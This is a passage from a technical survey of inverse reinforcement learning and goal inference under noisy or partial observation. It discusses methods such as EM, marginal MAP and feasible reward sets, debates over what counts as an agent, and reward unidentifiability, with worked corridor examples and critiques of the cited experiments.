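Loudness falls with the square of distance, so one reading suggests how far away the robot is but not which way it is moving. Shahryari and Doshi therefore let the sound vary continuously within each time step. For a robot moving in a straight line at constant speed, the intensity is

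$$I(t)=\frac{k}{at^2+bt+c},$$

and the learner fits this curve to the readings. A rising curve means that the robot is approaching. The observation thus depends on both the robot's state and its action. There are too many possible trajectories to list, so the expectation step uses *Gibbs sampling*, which starts from one guessed trajectory and repeatedly redraws single states or actions at random, given their neighbours and the sound.

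They compared EM with a method that picks, at each time step, the state and action that best explain the sound. They call this the "most likely trajectory", but it ignores whether one state could follow from another, so it is a weaker baseline than the single most likely path would be. They measured *inverse learning error*, the value an agent would lose, under the true reward, by following the policy that the learned reward implies. In simulations of the patrol and of a drone that the learner could only hear, EM's advantage grew as the researchers added noise to the sound.

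They also ran the patrol with real robots, giving the learner 30 minutes per run. It reached the target unseen in 7 of 10 runs with EM, 4 of 10 with the simpler method and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. The results are good evidence that learning from observation works better than setting off at random. They are much weaker evidence that EM works better than the simpler method, since two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this large in EM's favour almost one time in five.

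### Local optima, running time and the assumed sensor

EM improves its guess step by step, so it can get stuck at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Suppose a sensor in the corridor shows the agent's distance from the start but not the side. In ten two-step trips, the agent ends at distance 2 eight times and back at the start twice. Distance 2 could mean two steps right or two steps left. The observer also clearly sees one other step, which is to the right. If EM starts from $p = 0.6$, it settles at 0.89 (θ = 2.1). If it starts from 0.3, it settles at 0.18 (θ = −1.5), which would mean the agent prefers left.

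The usual remedy is to run EM from several random starting points, but the observer must then choose among the answers. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random behaviour. In this example, that rule would choose 0.18, although 0.89 makes the observations about six times as probable. Choosing the answer that gives the observed trace the highest probability would be safer.

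Restarts also take time, which is limited in the patrol task. Arora and colleagues simulated a learner watching two guards. When the learner could see little of the hallway, ordinary EM failed to finish in time in more than half the runs. Even with a full view, about 10% of runs timed out, and the learner reached its target unseen in at most 40% of runs. A version that processed one trajectory at a time, and carried over its weights and feature counts from earlier trajectories, learned about equally accurate rewards much faster. With a full view, it succeeded in about 65% of runs.

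Some of this computation is unnecessary in small worlds. Running the exact update from the corridor example forwards through the trace, then combining it with a similar backwards pass, gives the expected feature counts without listing or sampling any paths.

No amount of computing corrects a wrong sensor model. Suppose the corridor's original sensor, which reverses 20% of reports, watches an agent that steps right 70% of the time. In a long record, 62% of the reports will be "right". The estimate depends heavily on the error rate that the observer assumes:

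| Assumed error rate | Estimated $p$ | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

A longer record makes each estimate more precise but does not bring the wrong ones any closer to the truth.

### The marginal-MAP method

*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, from 2021, set out to avoid EM's slowness and its local optima. MAP stands for *maximum a posteriori*, the most probable value given the data and a prior. "Marginal" means that the method adds up the probabilities of all the hidden possibilities:

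$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\;P(\theta)\prod_{o}\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\prod_t O(o_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

An occluded step contributes a factor of 1 to the last product. The method improves θ by following the gradient of the whole expression, whereas EM alternates between reconstructing the steps and refitting the weights. The two differ more in how they search than in what they optimise, since EM also looks for weights that make the trace probable. Both can get stuck at a local optimum. The main addition to the objective is the prior $P(\theta)$, which pulls the estimate towards plausible weights when data are scarce.

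The first test was a four-by-four grid in which a drone watches a fugitive who wants to reach one cell and avoid two others. Trees hide some cells, and a tunnel leads into the goal. When the fugitive reaches the goal, the drone's sensors have a 30% chance of placing him back at the tunnel's entrance. The baseline was a 2016 EM algorithm by Kenneth Bogert and colleagues, extended with the same sensor model. The marginal-MAP method had lower inverse learning error than EM at occlusion levels from 10% to 40%, and at noise levels from 20% to 45% in traces without occlusion. EM was slightly faster on this small grid.

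In the second test, a robot arm learned to sort onions from 12 recordings of a person doing the job. The task had 144 states, five actions and six features, such as "put a blemished onion in the bin". People walking past the camera hid an average of four states per recording, and the vision software was wrong about 30% of the time. The marginal-MAP method again had the lower error and ran more than ten times as fast as EM. The arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy:

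| | Marginal MAP | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions put in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions left out | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions left out | 7 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Recall | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The counts add up to 30 blemished onions in one test and 25 in the other, so the two policies sorted different batches. The arm's own vision errors while sorting also affect the scores. The marginal-MAP method's advantage in these tests is probably real, but its source is unclear because only that method had a prior. A fairer test would give EM the same prior and an exact expectation step, which was feasible here at about 100,000 multiplications per time step.

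More recent papers deal with other hidden quantities. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) uses EM where the record contains the agent's states and actions but not its current intention, which can change, and each intention has its own reward function. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) studies agents whose reward depends on the stage they have reached in a task, when the learner sees neither the reward nor the stage. In both, the hidden quantity is part of the agent's task. The 2017 and 2021 papers remain useful because they deal directly with errors in the observer's view.

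### Returning a set of rewards

All these methods return one set of weights, even when very different weights would explain the trace almost as well. An observer who receives only θ = 0.31 cannot tell whether θ = 2 is also plausible. Recent methods instead return the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function consistent with the behaviour.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define the set for several imperfect agents. For agent $k$, let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of its time that it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, counting later steps for less. The observer also declares a tolerance $\epsilon_k$, the most reward that the agent can be losing through its mistakes. The feasible set is then

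$$\mathcal{R}=\Big\{r:\ \max_{d}\, r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\epsilon_k\ \text{ for every agent } k\Big\},$$

where $d$ ranges over everything that an agent could do in that environment. The rewards in $r$ are non-negative and add up to 1, which gives the tolerance a fixed scale. Each new agent adds a constraint, so more evidence can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The definition also needs no formula for how agents make mistakes, only a limit on what the mistakes cost.

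Suppose that in the corridor a step right earns $x$ and a step left earns $1-x$. If an agent steps right 90% of the time and the tolerance is 0.1, every $x$ from 0.44 to 1 is feasible. This range excludes a strong preference for the left but includes $x = 0.5$, which rewards both directions equally and so makes any behaviour optimal. Kim and colleagues call such rewards degenerate. They suggest that an observer who needs a single answer choose the feasible reward under which the agents most outperform a poor baseline, such as acting at random.

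The test used 20-by-20 grids with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each agent knew one shortcut and otherwise took the route that would be best without any. The score was how much value the truly best policy would lose under the learned reward, so lower is better. As the number of agents rose from 1 to 20, the loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for a maximum-entropy method. The test favours the feasible-set method, because at every shortcut 19 of the 20 agents make the same mistake, and a method that fits the most common behaviour will learn that mistake. Such shared mistakes also occur in practice, and more data of the same kind does not remove them.

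The tolerances are the method's weak point. If $\epsilon_k$ is too small, the set can exclude the true reward, and if it is too large, the set excludes very little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tolerances are often unknown and suggest tuning them.

Their method also assumes that the observer can estimate $d_k$ from complete trajectories. If some steps are hidden, a cautious observer could accept any reward that is feasible under at least one way of filling the gaps. Suppose the observer of the corridor sees right-steps 40% of the time, left-steps 10% of the time and nothing the other 50% of the time. The agent then steps right between 40% and 90% of the time, and the feasible range of $x$ grows from 0.44–1 to 0.375–1. The observer can compute this range without assuming why steps are missing, so it holds even if the sensor hides one direction more than the other. Averaging over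 the gaps gives a single, more precise estimate, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the sensor model.

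## What the observer must assume about the agent

The methods for finding goals and rewards all assume that the observed object is an agent, and they return an answer even when it isn't. An observer using them on a ball rolling to the right along the corridor would soon be almost certain that its goal was R. Most of the methods also assume that the agent knows where everything is, but an agent with a mistaken belief can walk directly away from what it wants. The observer has to justify both assumptions or assign probabilities to the alternatives.

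### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the physical stance, which predicts a system from its mechanism, and the intentional stance, which treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "start heating when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the goal "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the mechanical one, which is a huge list of numbers.

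In the formal version, a *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* is something that pursues a goal. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed actions averaged over a list of devices, and $M_g$ the same average over a list of agents. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{trace})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

In the grid used by Orseau and colleagues, a device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent heads for one of four coloured goals and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. Their method averages over every possible rate, so the observer doesn't have to specify one.

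Suppose a device in the corridor chooses each step based only on its previous step, while an agent wants to reach the left end, the right end, or a door partway along. The observer sees every step clearly.

| Behaviour | $M_g$ | $M_d$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps right, not reaching the door | 1/11 | 1/20 | 0.65 |
| Ten steps, alternating right and left | 1/2,772 | 1/60 | 0.02 |
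| Two five-step trips to the door, from opposite sides | 0.031 | 1/150 | 0.82 |
| Four such trips, two from each side | 0.016 | 1/2,430 | 0.97 |

Reaching one place from different starting points is much stronger evidence of agency than walking in a straight line, which a device that repeats its last step would also do. The probability that something is an agent also depends on the prior. If only 1% of the things in the corridor were agents, the four trips would raise that probability to 0.28 instead of 0.97. Sensor errors weaken the comparison further. With the corridor's original sensor, which reverses 20% of reports, two successive reports about a perfect alternator would differ only 68% of the time.

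With longer lists of explanations, the observer has to decide how heavily to penalise complicated ones. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that halves the weight of a device for every extra bit in its description. But any agent can also be described as a device whose program includes a planner, so the device description is never more than a fixed number of bits longer. A prior that also penalises long computations may instead make almost everything look like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for the computation their planning takes. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on goals. They describe the resulting probability as subjective, which seems right.

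### One behaviour, many agents

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) assumes the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more information than a trace provides. The observer then looks for an imagined environment, with a definition of success, in which this behaviour gives the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The imagined environment represents what the system believes, and the definition of success represents what it wants.

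Every system has at least one interpretation under which its behaviour is optimal. Even a stone behaves optimally if success is equally likely whatever it does. Less trivial interpretations are seldom unique. An agent that walks right may want coffee and believe the coffee is on the right, or want tea and believe the tea is there.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that some combination of goal and beliefs makes a system's behaviour the only optimal one if and only if that behaviour is deterministic. An ideal agent would choose randomly between stepping left and right only if both were equally good, and then always stepping right would be just as good. The behaviour of the noisily rational agent in the corridor therefore can't be the only optimal one for any combination of goal and beliefs.

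An agent with limited memory may do best by choosing at random. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Turning off with probability 1/2 at each exit gives him a 1/4 chance of success, the best he can do.

McGregor and colleagues conclude that their work casts doubt on whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents by behaviour, even in principle. The comparison by Orseau and colleagues can still be useful, since it asks which of two limited lists explains the behaviour better. But its result depends largely on how the lists are limited, because an observer who allows any goal together with any beliefs can explain anything as the act of an agent.

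An interpretation can still be somewhat consistent over time. If it fits the system now, an updated version will fit after the next step. The update applies Bayes' rule to what the system has seen and also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. This assumption is needed for cases like someone pressing a lift button again because they are unsure whether the first press worked. The second press matters only if the first one failed, so the person acts as if it did.

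Knowing a system's internal states narrows the possibilities. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require each internal state to correspond to a belief, and each new input to move the system to a state that corresponds to the correct Bayesian posterior. The system's actions must also be optimal given those beliefs. A counter that goes up by one for every "right" report from the corridor and down by one for every "left" meets the belief requirement under more than one interpretation. A reading of $n$ can represent odds of $2.85^n$ in favour of R, which are correct for a sensor that errs 20% of the time, or odds of $9^n$, which would be correct if the reports were always true. At least one of these interpretations must involve a false belief about the sensor.

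### The choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on four choices by the observer, which they call a reference frame:

- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- **A set of causal variables.** These determine whether the system is the source of its own actions. One choice of variables can identify an agent where another finds none.
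- **A notion of goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be pursuing that temperature, so the observer needs a rule for which goals are meaningful.
- **A notion of adaptation.** A fixed table of responses is adaptive in the sense that its outputs vary with its inputs, but not in the sense that the table itself changes.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. As an example of how the boundary matters, suppose a robot in the corridor moves away from its goal on 10% of steps because its wheels turn the wrong way. The robot is noisily rational if the boundary includes the wheels, but if it includes only the controller, the controller is perfectly rational and the 10% error rate is part of the transition function. The choice of boundary would not change the probability that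 an observer who sees only positions assigns to each goal, but it would change the observer's conclusion about the agent's competence.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives a physical example based on the thought experiment of Maxwell's demon. A gas fills two chambers, and a demon opens a door between them only for molecules moving from right to left. All the gas ends up on the left, wherever the molecules started, so an observer who ignores the demon could say that the gas has the goal of shrinking. If there are 100 molecules, the gas loses 100 bits of information about which chamber each one started in. The demon's memory holds those bits, so the gas and demon together lose no information, and the apparent goal disappears when the observer considers both.

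The choice of frame still has consequences that an observer can test. If the demon sometimes stops working, the description of the gas as wanting to shrink will fail at those times. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible rule for choosing a frame, and it is probably the best one for an observer who wants to predict behaviour.

### The case for examining internal processing

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) rejects this relativity because that would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. The paper also argues that behaviour alone is inadequate evidence. The best poker player can lose through bad luck, and a brain can't carry out its intentions if the body prevents it. Systems with very different mechanisms can also behave alike,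 so an observer might mistake mimicry for agency.

Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems pass their input on, changed only by scaling and noise. Class II systems transform it by a fixed rule and may keep a memory. Class III systems change their rule as a result of their own activity. Kagan and colleagues argue that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that this isn't sufficient.

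The poker example is weaker than it looks, because the results of enough hands would show who plays best. The argument about mimicry is stronger, since even unlimited observations can't distinguish two mechanisms that would always behave identically. But the classes still leave the observer some choices. Counting a learning program's adjustable weights as part of its memory, with a fixed rule for updating them, would move the program from Class III to Class II. The paper puts "on/off" thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch between on and off, in Class II.

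The two sides are partly answering different questions. AlphaGo's move-picking network doesn't change while it plays, so under these definitions it is at most Class II and not an agent. An observer can still predict its moves by assuming its goal is to win. Kagan and colleagues are also concerned with responsibility and moral status, for which successful prediction may not be enough.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

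Suppose an agent wants either coffee or tea, with equal probability. The two are on opposite shelves, and the agent always goes to the shelf where it believes its drink is. Let $q$ be the observer's probability that the agent believes the coffee is on the right. There are four possible combinations:

| Agent wants | Believes the coffee is on the | Goes | Prior if $q=0.5$ | Prior if $q=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
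| coffee | right | right | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| coffee | left | left | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| tea | right | left | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| tea | left | right | 0.25 | 0.025 |

If the agent goes right, only the first and last rows remain. An observer with no idea what the agent believes gives "wants coffee" a probability of 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5, as before. An observer who is 95% sure that the agent believes the coffee is on the right gives it 0.475 / 0.50 = 0.95.

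Even the uninformed observer has learned that the agent's goal and belief are linked. If the agent later asks where the coffee is kept, or turns away from a shelf of tea, the observer can work out the goal and belief behind the earlier step.

The observer might get the 0.95 from knowing what the agent has seen. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the agent has looked at the shelves with the coffee on the right, and otherwise it guesses, then $q = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$. Other uncertainties weaken the conclusion. If the agent goes to the wrong shelf 10% of the time, the same step gives coffee a probability of 0.86. If the observer must also rely on a report that is wrong 20% of the time, the probability falls to 0.72.

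The coffee's true position matters only because it affects what the agent believes. Suppose someone swaps the tins while the agent is out of the room. The agent still wants coffee and goes right, where the coffee was and the tea now is. An observer who saw the swap but forgets that the agent didn't will conclude that the agent wants tea, while an observer who also missed it will correctly conclude that the agent wants coffee. Knowing more than the agent can therefore make an observer's inference worse if the observer assumes that the agent knows the same things.

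The observer can do an exact update by keeping a weight for every combination of state, belief and goal. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objects the agent can't see, because the agent may have a belief about each one.

### ToMnet's false-belief test

In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether ToMnet could learn to allow for false beliefs without a hand-written model of them. They based the test on the Sally–Anne task from child psychology, in which a child watches someone leave an object in one place, sees it moved while that person is away, and is asked where the person will look for it.

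In the grid version, each agent had to reach a marked cell before collecting its favourite object. When it stepped on the marked cell, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly change places. The agents had memory but could see only two cells in each direction, so they missed swaps further away. ToMnet saw the whole grid, including every swap. The researchers trained it on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others, after showing it four past episodes of each.

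In the main test, the researchers led the agent past its favourite object to the marked cell and measured how much a swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back. A swap within view reduced it sharply and a swap out of view had no effect, as ToMnet predicted. ToMnet was less exact across a wider range of mazes, where it predicted some effect from distant swaps. When the researchers mixed agents with different fields of view, ToMnet also learned to estimate from past behaviour how far each could see.

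The curves looked much the same when ToMnet had never seen a swap in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues took this as a sign that an understanding of false beliefs can arise just from watching competent agents with limited views. A more modest explanation is that ToMnet learned that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next step, which would be enough to pass much of the test. The experiment shows that a network can predict behaviour based on false beliefs, but not that it represents those beliefs.

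In a further experiment, the agents had learned to state where they thought each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict those statements from the agents' movements. This required training examples labelled with the agents' beliefs, which an outside observer rarely has.

### Information missing from the record

An agent can also look irrational because it knows something that the record omits, like the doctors who measured blood pressure. Benac and colleagues estimate how much information might be missing. They assume that the agents act almost optimally and look for the smallest adjustment to each trajectory's reward that would make the recorded actions look optimal:

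$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\ \sum_n \|z_n\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n,t}\big\|a_{nt}-\pi^*_\theta(z_n,x_{nt})\big\|\le\zeta.$$

Here $x_{nt}$ and $a_{nt}$ are the recorded observation and action at step $t$ of trajectory $n$, $\theta$ sets the reward that all trajectories share, and $z_n$ is the adjustment for that trajectory. The tolerance $\zeta$ limits the remaining mismatch. In practice, the method first runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, then freezes the shared reward and adds adjustments only where that reward fails.

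In a simulated navigation task, the agents knew whether to turn left or right at a fork, but the record contained only their positions. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning matched nearly all of the agents' actions away from the fork but only 67.9% near it. The adjustments raised the match near the fork to 99.6%. Their average size was 1.2. Adding a second fork controlled by the same hidden fact left the average almost unchanged, at 1.1, while adding a second, independent hidden fact raised it to 2.7.

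The researchers also used intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. The adjustment was 13.7 when the method used only the time of each decision, 13.6 when it also used some uninformative measurements, and 5.6 when it used everything recorded. The measure therefore seems to depend on information that matters for the decisions, not on the number of columns in the dataset.

The high match rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method fits each $z_n$ to the same actions it is then scored on. Interpreting the adjustments as signs of missing information also assumes that the agents don't make mistakes. An agent that stepped the wrong way 10% of the time would need adjustments too, even if its record were complete. The 5.6 for the full hospital records could therefore reflect unrecorded bedside information, differences between doctors, or mistakes.

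### Predicting the agent in a new setting

Observers often want to infer an agent's beliefs and goals to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out the extent to which past behaviour can determine such predictions. They assume that the agent has a model of cause and effect and chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume *grounding*, meaning the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer has watched it. The observer knows the distribution of every recorded variable, including utility, under each action.

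In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Recovery depends on the treatment and on a blood-pressure variable $Z$, which equals 1 in 40% of patients. Among those patients, treatment 0 works half the time and treatment 1 always works. What will the system choose if every patient also takes a drug that sets $Z$ to 1?

The observer can't rule out either treatment, even though treatment 1 seems the obvious choice. The past data cover patients who have $Z=1$ naturally. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what happens when a drug changes $Z$, so the system may believe that either treatment would cure all of them or none. It may therefore expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. Because these ranges overlap, the system could prefer either treatment.

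In general, the observer can rule out action $d^*$ if the lowest possible value of some other action $d$ is above the highest possible value of $d^*$. When utility is 0 or 1 and the observer has no other information about the patient, the condition is

$$P_d(z,\,Y=1)\;>\;P_{d^*}(z,\,Y=1)+1-P_{d^*}(z),$$

where $Y=1$ means recovery and $z$ is the value that the change imposes. Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. Whenever it fails for every alternative to $d^*$, some model that fits all the past data would make $d^*$ the best choice.

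If a share $p$ of patients naturally had $Z=1$, with the same success rates, the condition for ruling out treatment 0 would be $p > 0.5p + 1 - p$, or $p > 2/3$. An observer can therefore make firm predictions about a new setting only if the agent has already spent much of its time in similar conditions. Observing the agent in several settings also helps. If the observer knows that something about $Z$ will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action.

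Weaker assumptions widen the ranges. In the original example, the system could consider treatment 1 worse than treatment 0 by as much as 0.4. If the system's beliefs about the familiar setting can be off by up to 0.1 in total probability, Bellot and colleagues estimate a worst case of 0.55, but they used random sampling, which can miss the extreme. Moving 0.1 of the probability for each treatment in the least favourable way gives 0.6. If the system pursues a stand-in for recovery, and the observer knows only that the stand-in is present in at least 90% of recoveries, the worst case is 0.64.

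These limits are mathematical and don't measure how often predictions fail. They also assume accurate records of every variable, so noisy or missing observations would make prediction even harder.

### Recovering a world model by querying the agent

An observer who can give the agent goals and see how it responds can learn much more about its model of the world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates and extends an earlier theorem of this kind. If the agent can pursue a large family of goals almost as well as possible, the observer can use its choices alone to estimate the probability of each result of each action.

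In this method, the observer offers the controller bets. Suppose that when the corridor robot's controller commands a step to the right, the robot moves right 90% of the time. The observer gives the controller a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can start with "left" and then have at most $k$ of the next 50 commanded right-steps succeed, or start with "right" and then have more than $k$ succeed. The opening move shows which result the controller assigns the higher probability. As the observer raises $k$, a perfect controller switches from "right" to "left" at $k=45$, which gives an estimate of 45/50, or 0.9.

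For deterministic agents, the theorem limits the error in the estimate of a probability $p$ to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of stages in the goal and $\delta$ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. The 50-step bet has 101 stages. If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.045. With 1,001 stages, the limit is 0.014.

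Cifuentes extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided they achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. The limit is looser, at about 0.085 for the same bet. So an agent can't completely hide its knowledge of the world by randomising. He also shows that the agent needs to be competent at fewer kinds of goal than the original theorem required.

This doesn't contradict Bellot and colleagues, because their observer watches an agent pursue one objective, while the observer in Cifuentes's theorem chooses the objectives and can ask about situations that have never come up. Querying doesn't reveal the agent's own goals, since the observer supplies the goals, and it recovers only the effects of actions available to the agent. If the medical system can't prescribe the second drug, these queries won't show what it believes the drug would do.

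## What cannot be inferred however long the observer watches

Some questions about an agent stay open after any number of steps, because the competing answers predict exactly the same data. They differ from questions that only need more data, such as whether the agent in the corridor steps right 74% or 73% of the time. If the sensor is perfect and 74% is correct, about 18,000 steps will on average bring the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of 74%.

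Two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ are *indistinguishable* if

$$P(o \mid H_1) = P(o \mid H_2)\quad\text{for every possible trace } o.$$

A hypothesis here is a full account of what the observer doesn't know, which may include the agent's goal, its error rate and the sensor's error rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two indistinguishable hypotheses never change, so odds that start at 3 to 1 are still 3 to 1 after a million steps. A quantity such as the goal is identifiable if no two indistinguishable hypotheses assign it different values.

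Some ambiguity remains even when the observer sees every state and action perfectly. The observation functions can add more, and a better sensor can remove only this added ambiguity.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

A perfectly rational agent may have several equally good actions, so its reward function does not always fix the probability of a trace. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), therefore asked which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the answer as

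$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

where $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the transition probabilities under the policy and under action $a$, and $R$ lists the reward for each state. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the long-run value of each state if the agent keeps to its policy. The inequality requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to a state at least as valuable as any other action would.

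Suppose the corridor has only three cells, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent always moves right until it reaches cell 3, where it stays. The condition then reduces to $R_3 \ge R_2$ and $R_1 \le 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$. The rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.8, 1) and (0.8, 0, 1) all satisfy it. An agent with the last of these likes cell 1 almost as much as cell 3, but an observer cannot learn this by watching it move right, however long they watch.

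A constant reward makes any behaviour optimal, so an observer who assumes only that the agent acts optimally can never rule it out. The observer can rule it out by assuming that the agent is noisily rational, because such an agent would step at random if its reward were constant.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best actions unchanged, and noisily rational behaviour too if $\beta$ shrinks to match.

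*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show that one can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are optimal. Along any trajectory, the discounted extra terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. (If the task can end, $\Phi$ must be zero at the end.) Every way of behaving from that start gains or loses the same amount. Noisily rational behaviour is also unchanged, because the values of all the actions in a state shift equally.

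For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 10 for reaching the right end of a long corridor and nothing for anything else. Setting $\Phi$ to the value of each cell produces a second agent that gets no reward for reaching the end. It gets zero for every step right and a penalty for every step left, with a penalty of 1.9 for stepping left from the cell next to the right end and about 1.5 from two cells further back. The two agents behave identically everywhere, even though the first wants to reach the right end and the second wants to avoid going left.

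Ng and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping and rescaling are the only changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies in every environment. Adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward is shaping with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ if the task never ends. If the agent can end the task, the constant may change which policy is optimal. An agent one step from a prize of 10 that ends the task would normally take it. With 2 added to every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, taking the prize is worth 12 and wandering forever is worth 20.

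Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one with the original rewards and suitably different starting value estimates. For many common ways of choosing actions, the two learners behave identically throughout.

### What new environments can settle

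In the three-cell corridor, a wall between cells 2 and 3 would let an observer tell the rival rewards apart. Starting in cell 2, an agent with rewards (0.8, 0, 1) would go left, while one with (0, 0.8, 1) would stay where it is. Amin and Singh generalise this idea by calling ambiguity *experimental* if some environment would remove it and *representational* if none would. They show that, for rewards that depend only on the state, the only representational ambiguity is adding a constant and rescaling by a positive factor, provided the agent's true reward is not constant. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) therefore represent the same preferences on different scales.

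In their proof, an experimenter can change the environment's transitions at will. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, whether to stay in one state or move to the other. The experimenter drops the rejected states and repeats the process until only the best state remains. A similar process finds the worst. The agent then chooses, in each remaining state $s$, between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha_s$ or the best with probability $1-\alpha_s$. If the agent is indifferent at $\alpha_s = 0.3$, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from worst (0) to best (1). Each experiment with these gambles halves the range of possible values for every state at once. For the 121 cells of the eleven-by-eleven grid, about 20 experiments would determine every reward to within 0.01.

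Estimates of an agent's rewards from a single environment can be very inaccurate. Amin and Singh simulated agents in ten-by-ten mazes where one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even in the best estimate they obtained from any single maze, the largest error for a cell averaged more than 5.

The theorem assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If rewards can also depend on the move from one state to another, the experimenter cannot distinguish a reward function from its shaped versions in any environment, because the shaping terms cancel whatever the transition probabilities are.

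The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally in every new environment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, consider this and the theorem's other assumptions unlikely to hold for language models. They told GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid that contained a useless key. The model collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer who assumed optimal behaviour would conclude that the model valued keys. But the key might instead have distracted the model from its goal, and the moves don't show which explanation is right.

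### Goals and planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this problem is general. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $\rho$, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Even perfect knowledge of the policy $\pi$ does not rule out any pair $(\rho, R)$ for which $\rho(R)=\pi$.

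Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy $\pi$, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Changing the environment can't exclude these pairs, since a planner can specify any behaviour in any environment. For example, an agent that steps right in a corridor 90% of the time may want to go right and make mistakes 10% of the time, or want to go left and make mistakes 90% of the time.

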